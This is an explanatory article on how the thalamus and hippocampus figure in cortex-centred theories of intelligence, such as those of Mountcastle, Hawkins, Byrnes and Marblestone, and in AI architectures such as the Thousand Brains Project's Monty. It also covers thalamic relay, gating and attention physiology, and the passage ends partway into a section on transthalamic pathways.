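# The thalamus and hippocampus in brain-inspired theories of intelligence, and what they imply for AI architecture

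## What are the neocortex, thalamus and hippocampus, and what is a cortex-only model?

The neocortex, thalamus and hippocampus are three connected parts of the mammalian brain. The neocortex is the outer sheet, deeply wrinkled in humans. Mammals use it for perception, planning and voluntary movement, and people also use it for language. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped groups of cells near the middle of the brain, exchanges signals with the neocortex. The hippocampus, a folded strip of older and simpler tissue on the inner edge of each temporal lobe (the lower side of the brain, roughly behind the ear), is necessary for remembering new events. Several theories of intelligence, and some artificial intelligence (AI) projects that grew out of them, are called "cortex-only" because they place nearly all the thinking in the neocortex and either give the other two structures a supporting role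 or leave them out. The label covers at least three different claims, and some anatomy is needed to distinguish them.

### The three structures

The human neocortex is a sheet of tissue only a few millimetres thick. It has six layers, numbered from the surface down, which differ in their types of neuron and in how tightly the neurons are packed. In many areas, researchers who push an electrode straight down through the layers find cells that respond to the same patch of skin or the same spot in the visual field. A small vertical cylinder of such cells is called a cortical column, and Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, put its diameter at around 300 to 600 micrometres. Anatomists also divide the sheet into larger areas with different functions, such as V1, the primary visual area, at the back of the head, and M1, the primary motor area, near the top.

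The thalamus consists of many clusters of cells, called nuclei. First-order nuclei take their main input from the senses or from other structures below the cortex. For example, the lateral geniculate nucleus receives signals from the eyes. Higher-order nuclei take their main input from the neocortex and pass it on to other cortical areas, a route known as a transthalamic pathway. Signals from every sense except smell pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex. Even more fibres run from the cortex back to the thalamus, but most of them seem to adjust what the thalamus passes on rather than carry messages of their own. The thalamus's relay cells hardly excite one another, so whatever it computes depends on its exchanges with the neocortex and other regions.

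The hippocampus has a more intricate structure. It receives signals from much of the neocortex through a neighbouring strip called the entorhinal cortex. Its three main fields are the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. Kunze and Treves (2024), in *Neural computation in the mammalian hippocampus*, stress that all mammals share this arrangement and that reptiles and birds have a different one. The function of the hippocampus was unclear until the mid-twentieth century. In 1955 the anatomist Wendell Krieg tentatively described it as the motor division of the sense of smell. Two years later, a report on surgical patients with severe amnesia linked it to memory.

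The basal ganglia, which help select actions, and the cerebellum, which helps time and correct movements, also lie outside the neocortex. Both influence it, largely through the thalamus.

### From the eye to a memory

Suppose someone glances at a bicycle leaning on a fence and can say that evening where it was. Light from the scene falls on the retina, and about a million optic nerve fibres carry the resulting signals out of each eye. Most of the fibres that serve conscious sight end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, whose cells project mainly to layer 4 of V1. Hawkins and colleagues trace the signal from there to layer 3, just above, and then to layer 4 of the next area, where the same steps begin again. Cells in V1 respond to short edges at particular angles. Further along, cells in V4 respond to colours and moderately complex shapes, and further still, cells in the inferotemporal cortex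 respond to whole objects such as faces, tools or bicycles.

A second route between cortical areas goes through the thalamus. Large cells in layer 5 of each area send their output to parts of the brain that control movement, including eye movement. Each cell's output fibre also has a branch that goes to a higher-order nucleus of the thalamus, which passes the signal to the next cortical area. A signal from V1 can therefore reach V2 directly or through the thalamus.

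The signal has to leave the neocortex to become a memory. It passes from the temporal lobe to the entorhinal cortex, where layer II sends it on to the dentate gyrus. From there it goes to CA3, then to CA1, and then to layer V of the entorhinal cortex, which returns it to the neocortex. A shorter path runs from layer III of the entorhinal cortex straight to CA1. The cells in CA3 are unusual because they connect densely with one another. Kunze and Treves build on the theorist David Marr's 1971 idea that these connections let a fragment of an event bring back the rest. In the evening, a question about the fence would be the fragment, and it would bring back the memory of the bicycle.

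This route is simplified. Signals travel backwards as well as forwards at nearly every cortical step, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that V2 also gets visual input through the thalamus without that input first passing through V1. Still, the route shows that a model of the neocortex alone would have to begin after the thalamus has delivered the signal and end before the hippocampus has stored anything.

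### Mountcastle's proposal

Much of the case for concentrating on the neocortex goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. He discovered columns in the 1950s while recording from the touch area of cats. In 1978 he proposed that small circuits throughout the neocortex process signals in a similar way. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, V1 is visual because its input comes from the eyes, and M1 is motor because its output reaches the muscles.

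If one circuit, repeated many thousands of times, handles sight, touch, speech and planning, then a researcher who understands half a millimetre of cortex understands most of how it works, and an engineer can copy that circuit and connect as many copies as a job requires. Mountcastle expected that an account of the local circuit in any one area would apply widely. Experiments on development give the idea some support. When surgeons reroute the visual nerves of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway, the auditory cortex develops working visual responses, and people blind from birth use their visual cortex to read braille. People also learn to read, drive and do algebra, and evolution is unlikely to have produced a special circuit for any of these.

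Neuroscientists roughly agree on what the repeated circuit looks like, and they call it the canonical microcircuit. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* gives its basic scheme: the thalamus sends input to layer 4, layer 4 sends signals to layers 2 and 3, those layers send signals to layers 5 and 6, and layers 5 and 6 send signals back to the thalamus. So the circuit that is supposed to explain the neocortex starts and ends in the thalamus, which is outside the neocortex.

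Later writers have tended to state the proposal more strongly than Mountcastle did. The Information Philosopher notes that the word "algorithm" comes from Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Mountcastle wrote of a similar processing function. By 1997, in his review *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, he claimed a basic similarity only among modules within the same large division of the brain. He allowed that modules in different divisions may differ in cell types, connections and even mode of processing.

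Newer data fit that cautious version better than the bold one. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, measured gene activity in more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from eight areas of the human neocortex. They found the same 24 broad classes of cell in every area. Even areas with no visible layer 4 contained the kind of neuron that normally fills it. But the proportions varied widely between areas. Those layer 4 neurons made up 3 to 30 per cent of the excitatory cells (cells that make others more likely to fire), and the layer 5 neurons that send signals out of the cortex made up 0.1 to 5 per cent. V1 also had several cell types found nowhere else in the sample. The shared cell classes are good evidence that the areas have a common origin, but they leave open whether areas with such different proportions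 of cells do the same computation.

Electrode recordings of neurons' activity in living brains have led to a similar argument. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) pushed probes through the layers of 14 cortical areas in macaque monkeys and reported the same pattern in all of them, with fast rhythms strongest in the upper layers and slower ones strongest in the deep layers. A rival team disputed the word "ubiquitous" because it found the pattern in only about 60 per cent of recordings from another set of monkeys, as The Transmitter recounts in *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim*. The original team's own figure was 61 per cent when people judged the recordings by eye, and 64 or 81 per cent with two versions of its software. The teams' estimates are therefore closer than the dispute suggests,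 but they disagree about whether the pattern appears often enough to be called universal and whether the software reliably locates layer 4. Even areas that share the pattern could use these rhythms quite differently.

The column itself is in more trouble. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) collects three problems that seven decades of work have not removed:

- Responses change abruptly about every 500 micrometres in the touch cortex, but stained tissue shows no borders there.
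- Many areas, including the primary auditory cortex, do not respond in columns through all their layers.
- Columns come and go between species and even between individuals. Rats have cells tuned to the angle of an edge but no columns of them, and about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked the stripes that separate input from the two eyes, while members of the species that lack them see perfectly well.

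The canonical microcircuit avoids the first two difficulties because it specifies connections and sets no boundaries, but nobody has yet established that it holds across all mammals. *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) went further and found no consensus that a single circuit existed. It also said that deep learning had made little progress on reasoning or language, a claim that is now outdated.

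Even if the neocortex were completely uniform, that would only mean that one patch works like another. It would still be an open question whether any number of patches could produce intelligence without a thalamus to supply their input and connect them, or a hippocampus to record recent events.

### What "cortex-only" can mean

General intelligence is hard to define, but a workable definition is the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. A chess program that beats every human player does not have it if it can only play chess. A person who keeps old skills after a brain injury but can no longer retain new ones may still have lost something important. Under this definition, the claim that "the neocortex is enough for general intelligence" can mean any of three things.

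The boldest claim, an omission claim, is that the thalamus and hippocampus can be left out. In animals, the natural test is to take a structure away. Lesion studies compare people or animals that have damage to one part of the brain with those that don't, and look for what the damaged group can no longer do. Rats with hippocampal damage are poor at learning where a platform is hidden in a pool of cloudy water, though they swim well and try to get out. Lesion results can be misleading, however. Kunze and Treves describe a 1978 experiment in which monkeys failed badly at recognising objects only when they had lost both the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure; losing either alone did far less harm. In a newer method, optogenetic silencing, researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light can switch them off briefly. They can then compare the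 same animal with and without those neurons working. Neither method can show that a machine would need the missing part, because the machine might do the same job another way.

A subtler position, the same-algorithm claim, is that the thalamus and hippocampus matter but run the same kind of learning as the neocortex. Byrnes (revised 2026) argues for something close to this in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex and says one of the thalamus's main functions is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm. He thinks someone who really understood one area of the neocortex would be well on the way to understanding any other part of the cortex.

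Anatomy gives Byrnes some support. The hippocampus is allocortex, a kind of cortex with about three layers. Together with the areas for smell, it makes up roughly a tenth of the human cortical sheet, and the neocortex makes up the rest. Byrnes points to the gradual transitions between the two and argues that unrelated algorithms do not shade into each other, since no series of useful programs leads step by step from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. That is a fair argument that the two are related, but related structures can still specialise. Kunze and Treves note that the hippocampus has three distinct fields in every mammal, and they find it hard not to see it as something like a chip for one particular function. Part of the disagreement is only about the definition of "cortex". A model with a neocortex and a hippocampus is cortex-only if "cortex" means the whole sheet,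 but has an extra part if it means only the six-layered portion. The thalamus is not cortex under either definition.

The last version, the single-network claim, is the engineering claim that one uniform trained network can do the work of all three structures, regardless of how the brain works. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights, which usually start out random, to reduce its errors. Most large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of nearly identical blocks. Each block uses attention to combine information at each position in a text with information from earlier positions. Attention compares a position's query with the keys stored for earlier positions, then blends their values,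 giving more weight to closer matches. The context window is the text or other input that the model can consult at one time. No part of the standard design is labeled "thalamus" or "hippocampus".

Even if the single-network claim proved true, that would not prove either of the others, because it is about what a machine can do and they are also about how brains work. Comparative anatomy is one reason to keep these questions separate. The bird hippocampus lacks the mammalian arrangement of dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, yet damage to the hippocampus makes food-storing birds forget where they hid their food. Kunze and Treves therefore allow that two or more different structures may be able to perform the same function. An AI system might likewise need to do what a hippocampus does without containing anything that resembles one anatomically.

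## Where do theories of intelligence place the thalamus and hippocampus?

Jeff Hawkins is probably the best-known advocate of explaining intelligence through the neocortex, but his first book also included the hippocampus, and his latest theory gives the thalamus a large role. Hawkins founded the brain-research company Numenta in 2005, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. In his first book, *On Intelligence* (2004), he put the hippocampus at the top of the cortical hierarchy. He proposed that each area of the neocortex predicts its own input and passes upward whatever it failed to predict, so the hippocampus receives and stores what no area below it could predict. For example, it would store almost nothing from a routine walk to work unless something unexpected happened, such as a water main bursting.

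### Columns that learn whole objects

Hawkins's later Thousand Brains Theory drops the idea that cortical areas form a single hierarchy. Hawkins thinks every cortical column learns whole objects, even in V1, which is usually described as detecting only edges, and that movement makes this possible. When a fingertip touches a mug, the column connected to it receives only a bit of edge or curve at a time. If the column also receives a signal about how the finger is moving, it can record where each feature lies, and after enough touches it has a three-dimensional model of the mug. Many columns build their own models of the same mug, which gives the theory its name.

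Hawkins and colleagues assign each part of this job to a layer. The sensed feature arrives in layer 4. Cells in layer 6a represent where the sensor is on the object, much as grid cells elsewhere in the brain represent where an animal is in a room. These two layers connect in both directions, so a feature can activate the locations where it occurs, and a location can activate its feature. Layer 3 pools successive features and stays steady while the finger moves, so its activity represents the whole mug. Long-range connections also let columns combine their results, which Hawkins and colleagues call voting. A single fingertip might need several touches to tell a mug from a bowl, but a whole hand can often do it in one grasp, because only one of the two objects fits the input to all the columns.

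The column also needs to represent the angle at which the sensor meets the object. Hawkins and colleagues assign that to layer 6b, and their explanation of it involves the thalamus.

### The thalamus as a rotating device

Suppose someone reads a line of text with their head tilted 20 degrees. The eyes roll back slightly to compensate, but most of the tilt reaches the retina, so every letter arrives at an unusual angle. The eye movements change too, because following the line now takes a diagonal movement relative to the head. People read on without much trouble, so something between the retina and their stored knowledge of letters must undo the tilt. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the relay cells of the thalamus do it, in three steps:

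1. Layer 6b represents the sensor's orientation relative to the object and signals it to the relay cells that supply the column.
2. The relay cells rotate the incoming feature to match the column's stored model, then send it to layer 4.
3. They rotate the incoming movement signal in the same way, and the result updates the location in layer 6a.

Commands that leave the column need the opposite rotation, from the object's orientation to the body's. These commands do not pass through the thalamus on their way to the lower motor centres, so Hawkins and colleagues propose that the output cells in layer 5a perform this rotation. Those cells also receive signals from layer 6b.

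The rotation must be done separately for each column because two fingers on the same mug usually touch it at different angles, although a single rotation might work for the whole retina. Hawkins had earlier considered doing the rotation inside the column, and Numenta's *Jeff Hawkins on Reference Frame Rotations* (2021) records the meeting at which he suggested the thalamus instead.

Higher areas have a further problem, because they learn how objects fit together. Take a cup with a logo on its side. A column in a lower area represents the logo while a column in the next area represents the cup. To learn how the logo sits on the cup, the higher column needs the angle between the two, but layer 6b in each column has only an angle relative to the eye. Both sets of layer 6b cells send fibres to the thalamic nucleus that supplies the higher area, and Hawkins and colleagues propose that this nucleus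 takes the difference. If the angle from eye to logo is 50 degrees and the angle from eye to cup is 20, the angle from logo to cup is 30:

| Situation | Eye to logo | Eye to cup | Logo to cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head upright | 50° | 20° | 30° |
| Head tilted by 15° | 65° | 35° | 30° |
| Head upright, cup turned by 40° | 90° | 60° | 30° |

Only the logo's 30-degree angle relative to the cup is worth storing, because it does not depend on the viewer. The higher column would learn this angle separately for each location, since a logo can bend in the middle and sit at 30 degrees on one side and 45 on the other. Hawkins and colleagues guess that the thalamus also computes relative size.

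Subtraction works only if all the rotations are in one plane. In three dimensions, an orientation is a rotation matrix, and the order of rotations matters. If *L* is the logo's orientation relative to the eye and *C* is the cup's, the logo's orientation relative to the cup is *C*⁻¹*L*. Tilting the head multiplies both by the same rotation *H*, which cancels: (*HC*)⁻¹(*HL*) = *C*⁻¹*H*⁻¹*HL* = *C*⁻¹*L*. So the idea still works, but the thalamus would have to do more than subtract one number from another.

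### Evidence for the rotation proposal

Most of the support for the proposal is anatomical. Fibres from layer 6b run both back to the nucleus that supplies their own column and forward to the next higher-order nucleus, so the two orientations could meet there. The proposal also gives a purpose to the very large number of fibres from cortex to thalamus.

The rest of the evidence Hawkins and colleagues give comes from everyday experience, including the tilted reader and vertigo. In vertigo, the balance organs of the inner ear send a false movement signal. If the thalamus used this signal, it would rotate everything wrongly, which would explain why the world seems to spin and why people misdirect their movements. But vertigo often comes with involuntary eye movements that sweep the image across the retina anyway, so it is weak evidence for this theory in particular. Hawkins and colleagues cite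 no recordings of relay cells performing such a rotation.

The known physiology of relay cells makes the proposal harder to believe. In monkeys, most relay cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus respond to small spots of light and have little preference for the angle of an edge. Strong preferences first appear in V1. To rotate an image, the nucleus would therefore have to redirect signals from one part of the visual field to another, but its relay cells hardly excite one another. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that the fibres from layer 6 cannot make a relay cell fire by themselves. The fibres might still select one of several inputs to the same cell, and so choose from a fixed set of rotations, but Hawkins and colleagues do not describe a circuit that could do this.

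Researchers could test this directly by recording from relay cells and layer 4 in a monkey that already knows an object well. If the theory is right, tilting the monkey or the object should change the signal to layer 4 only briefly, until layer 6b adjusts. If the signal keeps following the image on the retina, the thalamus is not correcting for the tilt. Researchers could also silence layer 6b with light. Animals should then have much more trouble recognising an object at a new angle than at the angle they learned.

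The claim that a column in V1 models whole objects is harder to check, because the column responds to a single feature at any moment and its model would be spread thinly over many cells. Hawkins and colleagues expect the model to be detectable only when an awake animal freely examines something familiar, and most experiments don't test animals this way.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Hawkins and colleagues, the project's researchers acknowledged that the thalamus might learn useful transformations other than rotation. For example, they have often discussed how people recognise a song in any key, without settling on an answer. The extension is natural, but if the thalamus can learn any transformation, failing to find rotation would be only weak evidence against the theory.

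### The hippocampus as a fast learner, and what Monty contains

Hawkins now works with the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit he created to turn the theory into software. Its researchers no longer treat the hippocampus simply as the top of a hierarchy. In the project's forum thread *Hippocampal - Entorhinal Complex*, a team member explains that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex first evolved to help animals find their way and quickly remember events. In this account, evolution then reused the same method of mapping things in space, packed it into a cortical column and repeated the column across the neocortex. Hawkins made the same case in a November 2025 project talk, *Discussing the Relationship Between Hippocampal Complex and Neocortex*. On this view, the main difference between the hippocampus and the neocortex is speed. The hippocampus stores new information quickly because it has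 spare connections ready for use, while a compact cortical column has room for fewer.

The evolutionary story is plausible, but it isn't the only one. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes draws on work by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek to argue that the earliest vertebrates already had a pallium, which later divided into the neocortex, the hippocampus and other parts. The neocortex and hippocampus could therefore resemble each other because they share an ancestor, without one being a copy of the other. The distinct fields of the mammalian hippocampus, which Kunze and Treves compared to a specialised chip, also count against the idea that the two differ mainly in speed.

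The theory suggests an easy way to build a hippocampus. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes three kinds of component in Monty, the project's software. Sensor modules turn raw input into a common format, a list of features with their positions and orientations. Learning modules act as cortical columns, and a motor system controls movement. A hippocampus would be another learning module, placed high in the system and set to learn very quickly.

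Fast learning is easier in software than in biology, because a computer can form a new association at once. The team could let most of Monty's modules learn quickly, and according to the forum reply, Monty might be "super-human" in this respect. But the team also sees a reason to limit fast learning in low-level modules, because if they keep changing what their outputs represent, the higher modules that depend on them will go wrong.

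Monty performs the rotation that the theory assigns to the thalamus, but does it inside the learning module, the component that stands for the cortex. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Reference Frame Transforms*, a sensor module first converts its input into shared coordinates. Each learning module then keeps many guesses about the object's orientation and uses each one to rotate the incoming features and movements. If a cup has turned 90 degrees to the left since Monty learned it, and the sensor moves across it from right to left, the module moves its estimated position on the stored cup from bottom to top.

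The Thousand Brains Project's model of the hippocampus is still at the planning stage. The project's *Glossary*, as it stood in May 2026, defines learning modules and sensor modules but has no entry for the thalamus or the hippocampus. The team has discussed related ideas in research meetings, including one in October 2025 on using the replay of remembered events to train cortical columns. In November, Viviane Clay suggested planning new actions with something like hippocampal preplay, in which cells run through a possible path before the animal takes it (*Discussing Attention, Causality, and the Role of the Hippocampus for Action Outputs*, 2025). In December, the team returned to rapid learning in the hippocampus (*Focus Week Recap on Actions and Behaviors*, 2025).

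### Byrnes on learning and steering

Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, instead draws the main boundary between brain parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal until the animal has had some experience. The hippocampus is an easy example, since a memory system is useless before it holds any memories. He thinks the same is true of the whole cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (part of the basal ganglia). Together these parts make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem.

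Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, contains built-in reactions, and supplies the rewards that guide learning elsewhere. A human and a squirrel might have broadly similar learning algorithms, but Byrnes suggests that the human brainstem rewards social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. The Steering Subsystem also does its own sensory processing. Mice flee from a dark shape growing overhead because a bird detector in the brainstem connects directly to an escape circuit. The visual cortex could not supply this reflex, because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical cells will come to represent birds.

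The thalamus does not fit neatly into this scheme. Byrnes says it does not learn entirely from scratch, even though it helps to run an algorithm that does. The hippocampus fits more easily because he considers it a kind of cortex. He compares the differences between cortical areas to different settings of one program, and those settings can include how fast each area learns.

In Byrnes's theory, a neocortex alone would therefore lack both the rest of the learning machinery and anything to steer it. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities described earlier, would probably need at least a built-in drive towards curiosity early in training. Otherwise it might never learn anything useful. Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that supplies drives, so their theories are more alike than their different terms suggest.

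Comparisons between species give Byrnes some support. The cortex and striatum, roughly speaking, make up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in some parrots, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large Learning Subsystem. However, the figures do not separate the neocortex from the hippocampus, and parrots lack a six-layered neocortex. If anything, parrots are evidence that a large learning system matters more than that kind of tissue.

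Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret, as Byrnes admits. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really copy adults who stick out their tongues. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds to learn.

### Marblestone's doubts

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, admires Byrnes's theory but is less sure what the cortex does. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* whether the cortex runs a universal learning algorithm, he replied that "we don't know". One possibility he likes is that each cortical area can predict any part of its input from any other part. A standard language model predicts the next word from the words before it, whereas such a cortex could just as easily fill a gap in the middle of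 a sentence, or predict a sound from a sight, without separate training for each task.

Marblestone suspects that researchers pay too much attention to architecture and too little to what each part of the brain is learning to do. In machine learning, a loss function is the score that a model is trained to reduce, and engineers usually choose a simple one, such as the error in predicting the next word. He thinks evolution may have produced many elaborate loss functions, which different brain areas use at different ages. If he is right, even a faithful copy of the wiring of the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus could learn poorly.

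Marblestone wonders whether the thalamus, besides relaying and blocking signals, might match keys in one cortical area with values in another, somewhat as attention does in a transformer. He also mentions the long-standing idea that the hippocampus trains the cortex by replaying memories, which might help explain how people keep learning throughout life. He presents both as open questions, so they are better read as suggestions for experiments than as a theory.

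### The shallow brain hypothesis

In their 2023 paper, "How deep is the brain?", Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru argue that theorists have overestimated how much the brain works as a long chain of cortical areas. The University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023) summarises their proposal that slow, deep processing from one cortical area to the next takes place alongside fast, shallow processing through structures below the cortex. The shallow routes can provide shortcuts to decisions.

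Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru's anatomical argument is that every cortical area, whether low or high in the hierarchy, sends signals to structures such as the brainstem, thalamus and striatum and receives signals from below the cortex. Hawkins and colleagues cite their paper to support the view that cortical areas can work in parallel. Hawkins needs these connections so that every column can learn whole objects, while Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru are more interested in what short routes can do without a long chain of cortical areas.

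Suzuki and Pennartz later helped to build a model of the idea. In *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026) describe the hypothesis as still unproven and show how it could work in a task for monkeys. At the start of each trial, a bar on the screen indicates which of two rules applies. Two squares of different brightness then appear, and the animal must look at the brighter one under one rule and the dimmer one under the other. Looking at the brighter square is close to a reflex, which the animal must suppress to look at the dimmer one.

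The model has a deep network for the cortex and a much smaller one for the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that helps control eye movements. Both send signals to the units that determine where the model looks. When the rule is to look at the dimmer square, the cortical network shuts off the smaller one. The simulated reaction times averaged 189 milliseconds for the brighter square and 241 for the dimmer one, close to the monkeys' 179 and 231.

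That match is encouraging, but the researchers built part of it into the model by wiring in the connection that shuts off the fast route. Under the easier rule, the fast route was always available, so a comparison between easy and hard choices there is more informative. The fast route tended to settle the easy choices, while the cortical network settled more of the hard ones. The model also fits earlier experiments in which macaques with cortical damage could still look at a target but had trouble looking away from it.

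The model's shortcut is the superior colliculus. Its thalamus only delivers visual input to the cortical network, and it has no hippocampus. The model supports the general point that a fast route outside the cortex can be useful, but it does not test whether intelligence depends on the thalamus.

### The case for a hippocampus in AGI

DeKraker, Eichert and colleagues (2024) state in the full title of *Towards AGI* that the hippocampus "is something you need", apparently a play on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even if they are right, a hippocampus may not be enough for AGI, and an engineer could supply one in many ways.

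A later position paper, *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is a Cornerstone to Human-Level AI* (2026), argues more fully for a similar conclusion. It compares neural network learning to implicit memory, the gradual learning of habits and skills that depends on the basal ganglia. Explicit memory, which people can consciously recall, depends on the hippocampus. According to the paper, long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and thinking about one's own thinking rely heavily on explicit memory, and implicit statistical learning alone cannot produce them.

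The argument depends on what counts as explicit memory in a machine. Language models already write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which is symbolic reasoning by any ordinary standard, without a component modelled on the hippocampus. A defender of the argument could reply that the context window serves as a temporary explicit memory. That would keep the claim that explicit memory is necessary, but it would also mean that a machine can have one without a separate hippocampus.

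### Which cortex-only claims each position accepts

None of these theorists defends the claim that intelligence can do without both the thalamus and the hippocampus. They disagree mainly about whether the structures share an algorithm and whether a machine needs separate parts for them.

| Position | Omission claim | Same-algorithm claim | Single-network claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project | Reject | Accept for the hippocampus, reject for the thalamus | Reject; they want many modules that learn locally |
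| Byrnes | Rejects | Largely accepts, with the thalamus as part of the machinery | Leaves open, but wants a separate source of drives |
| Marblestone | Does not defend | Undecided | Leaves open; expects loss functions to matter more |
| Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru | Reject for structures below the cortex | Do not adopt; they stress different kinds of processing | Doubt that a purely deep network is enough |
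| DeKraker and colleagues | Reject for the hippocampus | Take no position | Leave open how a machine should supply one |

The Thousand Brains Project is the hardest to classify because its theory of the brain requires the neocortex, hippocampus and thalamus, but its software may need only one type of module. Its researchers reject deep learning's single trained network, yet they expect copies of one module, running at different speeds, to cover both the neocortex and the hippocampus. In Monty, their software, that module also performs the rotation that they attribute to the thalamus.

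## How does the thalamus relay and gate signals to the cortex?

Hawkins's rotation proposal would have relay cells in the thalamus change the content of a message. Most physiologists start from a simpler account, in which a relay cell passes on much the same message it receives, and its other inputs control how strongly, if at all, the message gets through. For a long time, textbooks covered little beyond the relaying. Halassa (2025), in *A Decade of Thalamus*, thinks the relay picture lasted because it was simple, anatomically sound and consistent with most of the data.

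### Drivers and modulators

The relay is easiest to follow in the first-order nuclei. *Intralaminar and medial thalamic influence on cortical synchrony, information transmission and cognition* lists the main ones: the lateral geniculate nucleus for sight, part of the medial geniculate for hearing, and the ventral posterior nuclei for touch. Cells in the lateral geniculate respond to small spots of light, like the retinal cells that supply them, so the signal they relay evidently comes from the retina. But retinal fibres form only about 5 to 10 per cent of the synapses (contacts through which one neuron affects another) on these cells. Most of the rest come from layer 6 of the visual cortex, the brainstem and nearby inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less likely to fire.

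Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery explained this mismatch in *On the actions that one nerve cell can have on another* (1998) by dividing a relay cell's inputs into drivers and modulators. A driver determines what the cell's firing represents, such as a spot of light in a particular place. A modulator changes the size or timing of the response but mostly doesn't change what it represents. Counting synapses alone would wrongly suggest that the lateral geniculate relays signals from the brainstem and the cortex rather than from the retina.

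The two kinds of input also differ in their contacts and receptors. According to *The Role of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits in Language*, driving fibres make large contacts on or near the body of the relay cell and act only through fast receptors, so their effect is strong and immediate. Fibres from layer 6 make smaller contacts, some far out on the cell's branches, and act partly through slower receptors, which can leave the cell more or less excitable for some time.

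Modulators can greatly change what reaches the cortex. In mice, cells in the lateral geniculate respond much more strongly to rapidly changing images when the animal is alert than when it is resting quietly. *Brain State-Dependent Modulation of Thalamic Visual Processing by Cortico-Thalamic Feedback* (Reinhold, Resulaj and Scanziani, 2023) reports that silencing the feedback from the visual cortex greatly reduced this difference. The image comes from the eye, and the feedback adjusts how the thalamus relays it according to the animal's state.

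### Two ways of firing

A relay cell can pass on the same input in two ways, depending on its recent voltage. Its membrane contains T-type calcium channels, which stop working when the voltage inside the cell has been fairly high. The cell then fires single spikes, more of them for a stronger input, and physiologists call this tonic firing. If inhibition holds the voltage down for roughly a tenth of a second, the channels recover. The next excitation then opens them, calcium flows in, and the cell fires a rapid burst of several spikes.

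A burst is about the same size whatever triggers it, so it is poor at conveying how bright or loud something is, but it stands out well against a quiet background. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* (Koster and Mo, 2026), a review, describes tonic firing as the mode for faithful transmission and the burst as a "wake-up call". A computer model of the thalamus, *Transition between Functional Regimes in an Integrate-And-Fire Network Model of the Thalamus*, supports the claim about tonic firing, since its relay cells carried more information in tonic mode.

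*Higher-order thalamic bursts are drivers of attention control* reports recordings from the pulvinar, the main higher-order nucleus for vision, in awake macaques doing an attention task. Bursts there varied with attention and predicted the animals' behavior. This correlation is hard to reconcile with the older view that a bursting thalamus has stopped relaying signals. That view arose because relay cells burst rhythmically during deep sleep.

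### The reticular nucleus and Crick's searchlight

Much of the inhibition that switches relay cells between these modes comes from the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory neurons wrapped around the thalamus. Fibres running both ways between the thalamus and the cortex pass through this shell and give off branches there. The reticular cells send their own fibres back into the thalamus but not to the cortex. They are therefore well placed to inhibit one part of the thalamus in response to activity in another part or to signals from layer 6.

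Francis Crick built a theory of attention on this anatomy. In *Function of the thalamic reticular complex* (1984), he compared attention to a searchlight that briefly intensifies activity in one part of the thalamus and then moves to another. He suggested that the reticular nucleus controls which signals pass through the thalamus to the cortex. Active reticular cells would inhibit a patch of relay cells long enough to restore their T-type channels, and any of those cells still receiving strong input would then fire in a rapid burst.

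Kerry McAlonan, James Cavanaugh and Robert Wurtz tested whether attention gates visual signals in the thalamus in *Guarding the gateway to cortex with attention in visual thalamus* (2008). They recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus and the neighbouring part of the reticular nucleus as macaques attended to one stimulus or another. When a monkey attended to the stimulus that a cell responded to, geniculate cells fired more and reticular cells fired less. The change appeared in the first part of the response, so attention had altered the signal on its way to the cortex.

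Less inhibition and a stronger relay are consistent with an opening gate. The result fits Crick's mechanism less well, because he expected more activity in reticular cells to strengthen the response in the attended patch. Recordings also cannot show where the change began. The cortex may well have caused it through the layer 6 fibres that reach both structures. The increase in the geniculate also returned later in the response without a matching drop in the reticular nucleus, which suggests a second source.

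### From one cortical area to another through the thalamus

Fibres from layer 5 of the cortex make the same kind of large contact on relay cells in the higher-order nuclei as optic fibres make in the lateral geniculate. This resemblance is the main anatomical reason to think that higher-order nuclei relay messages from the cortex as well as being adjusted by it.

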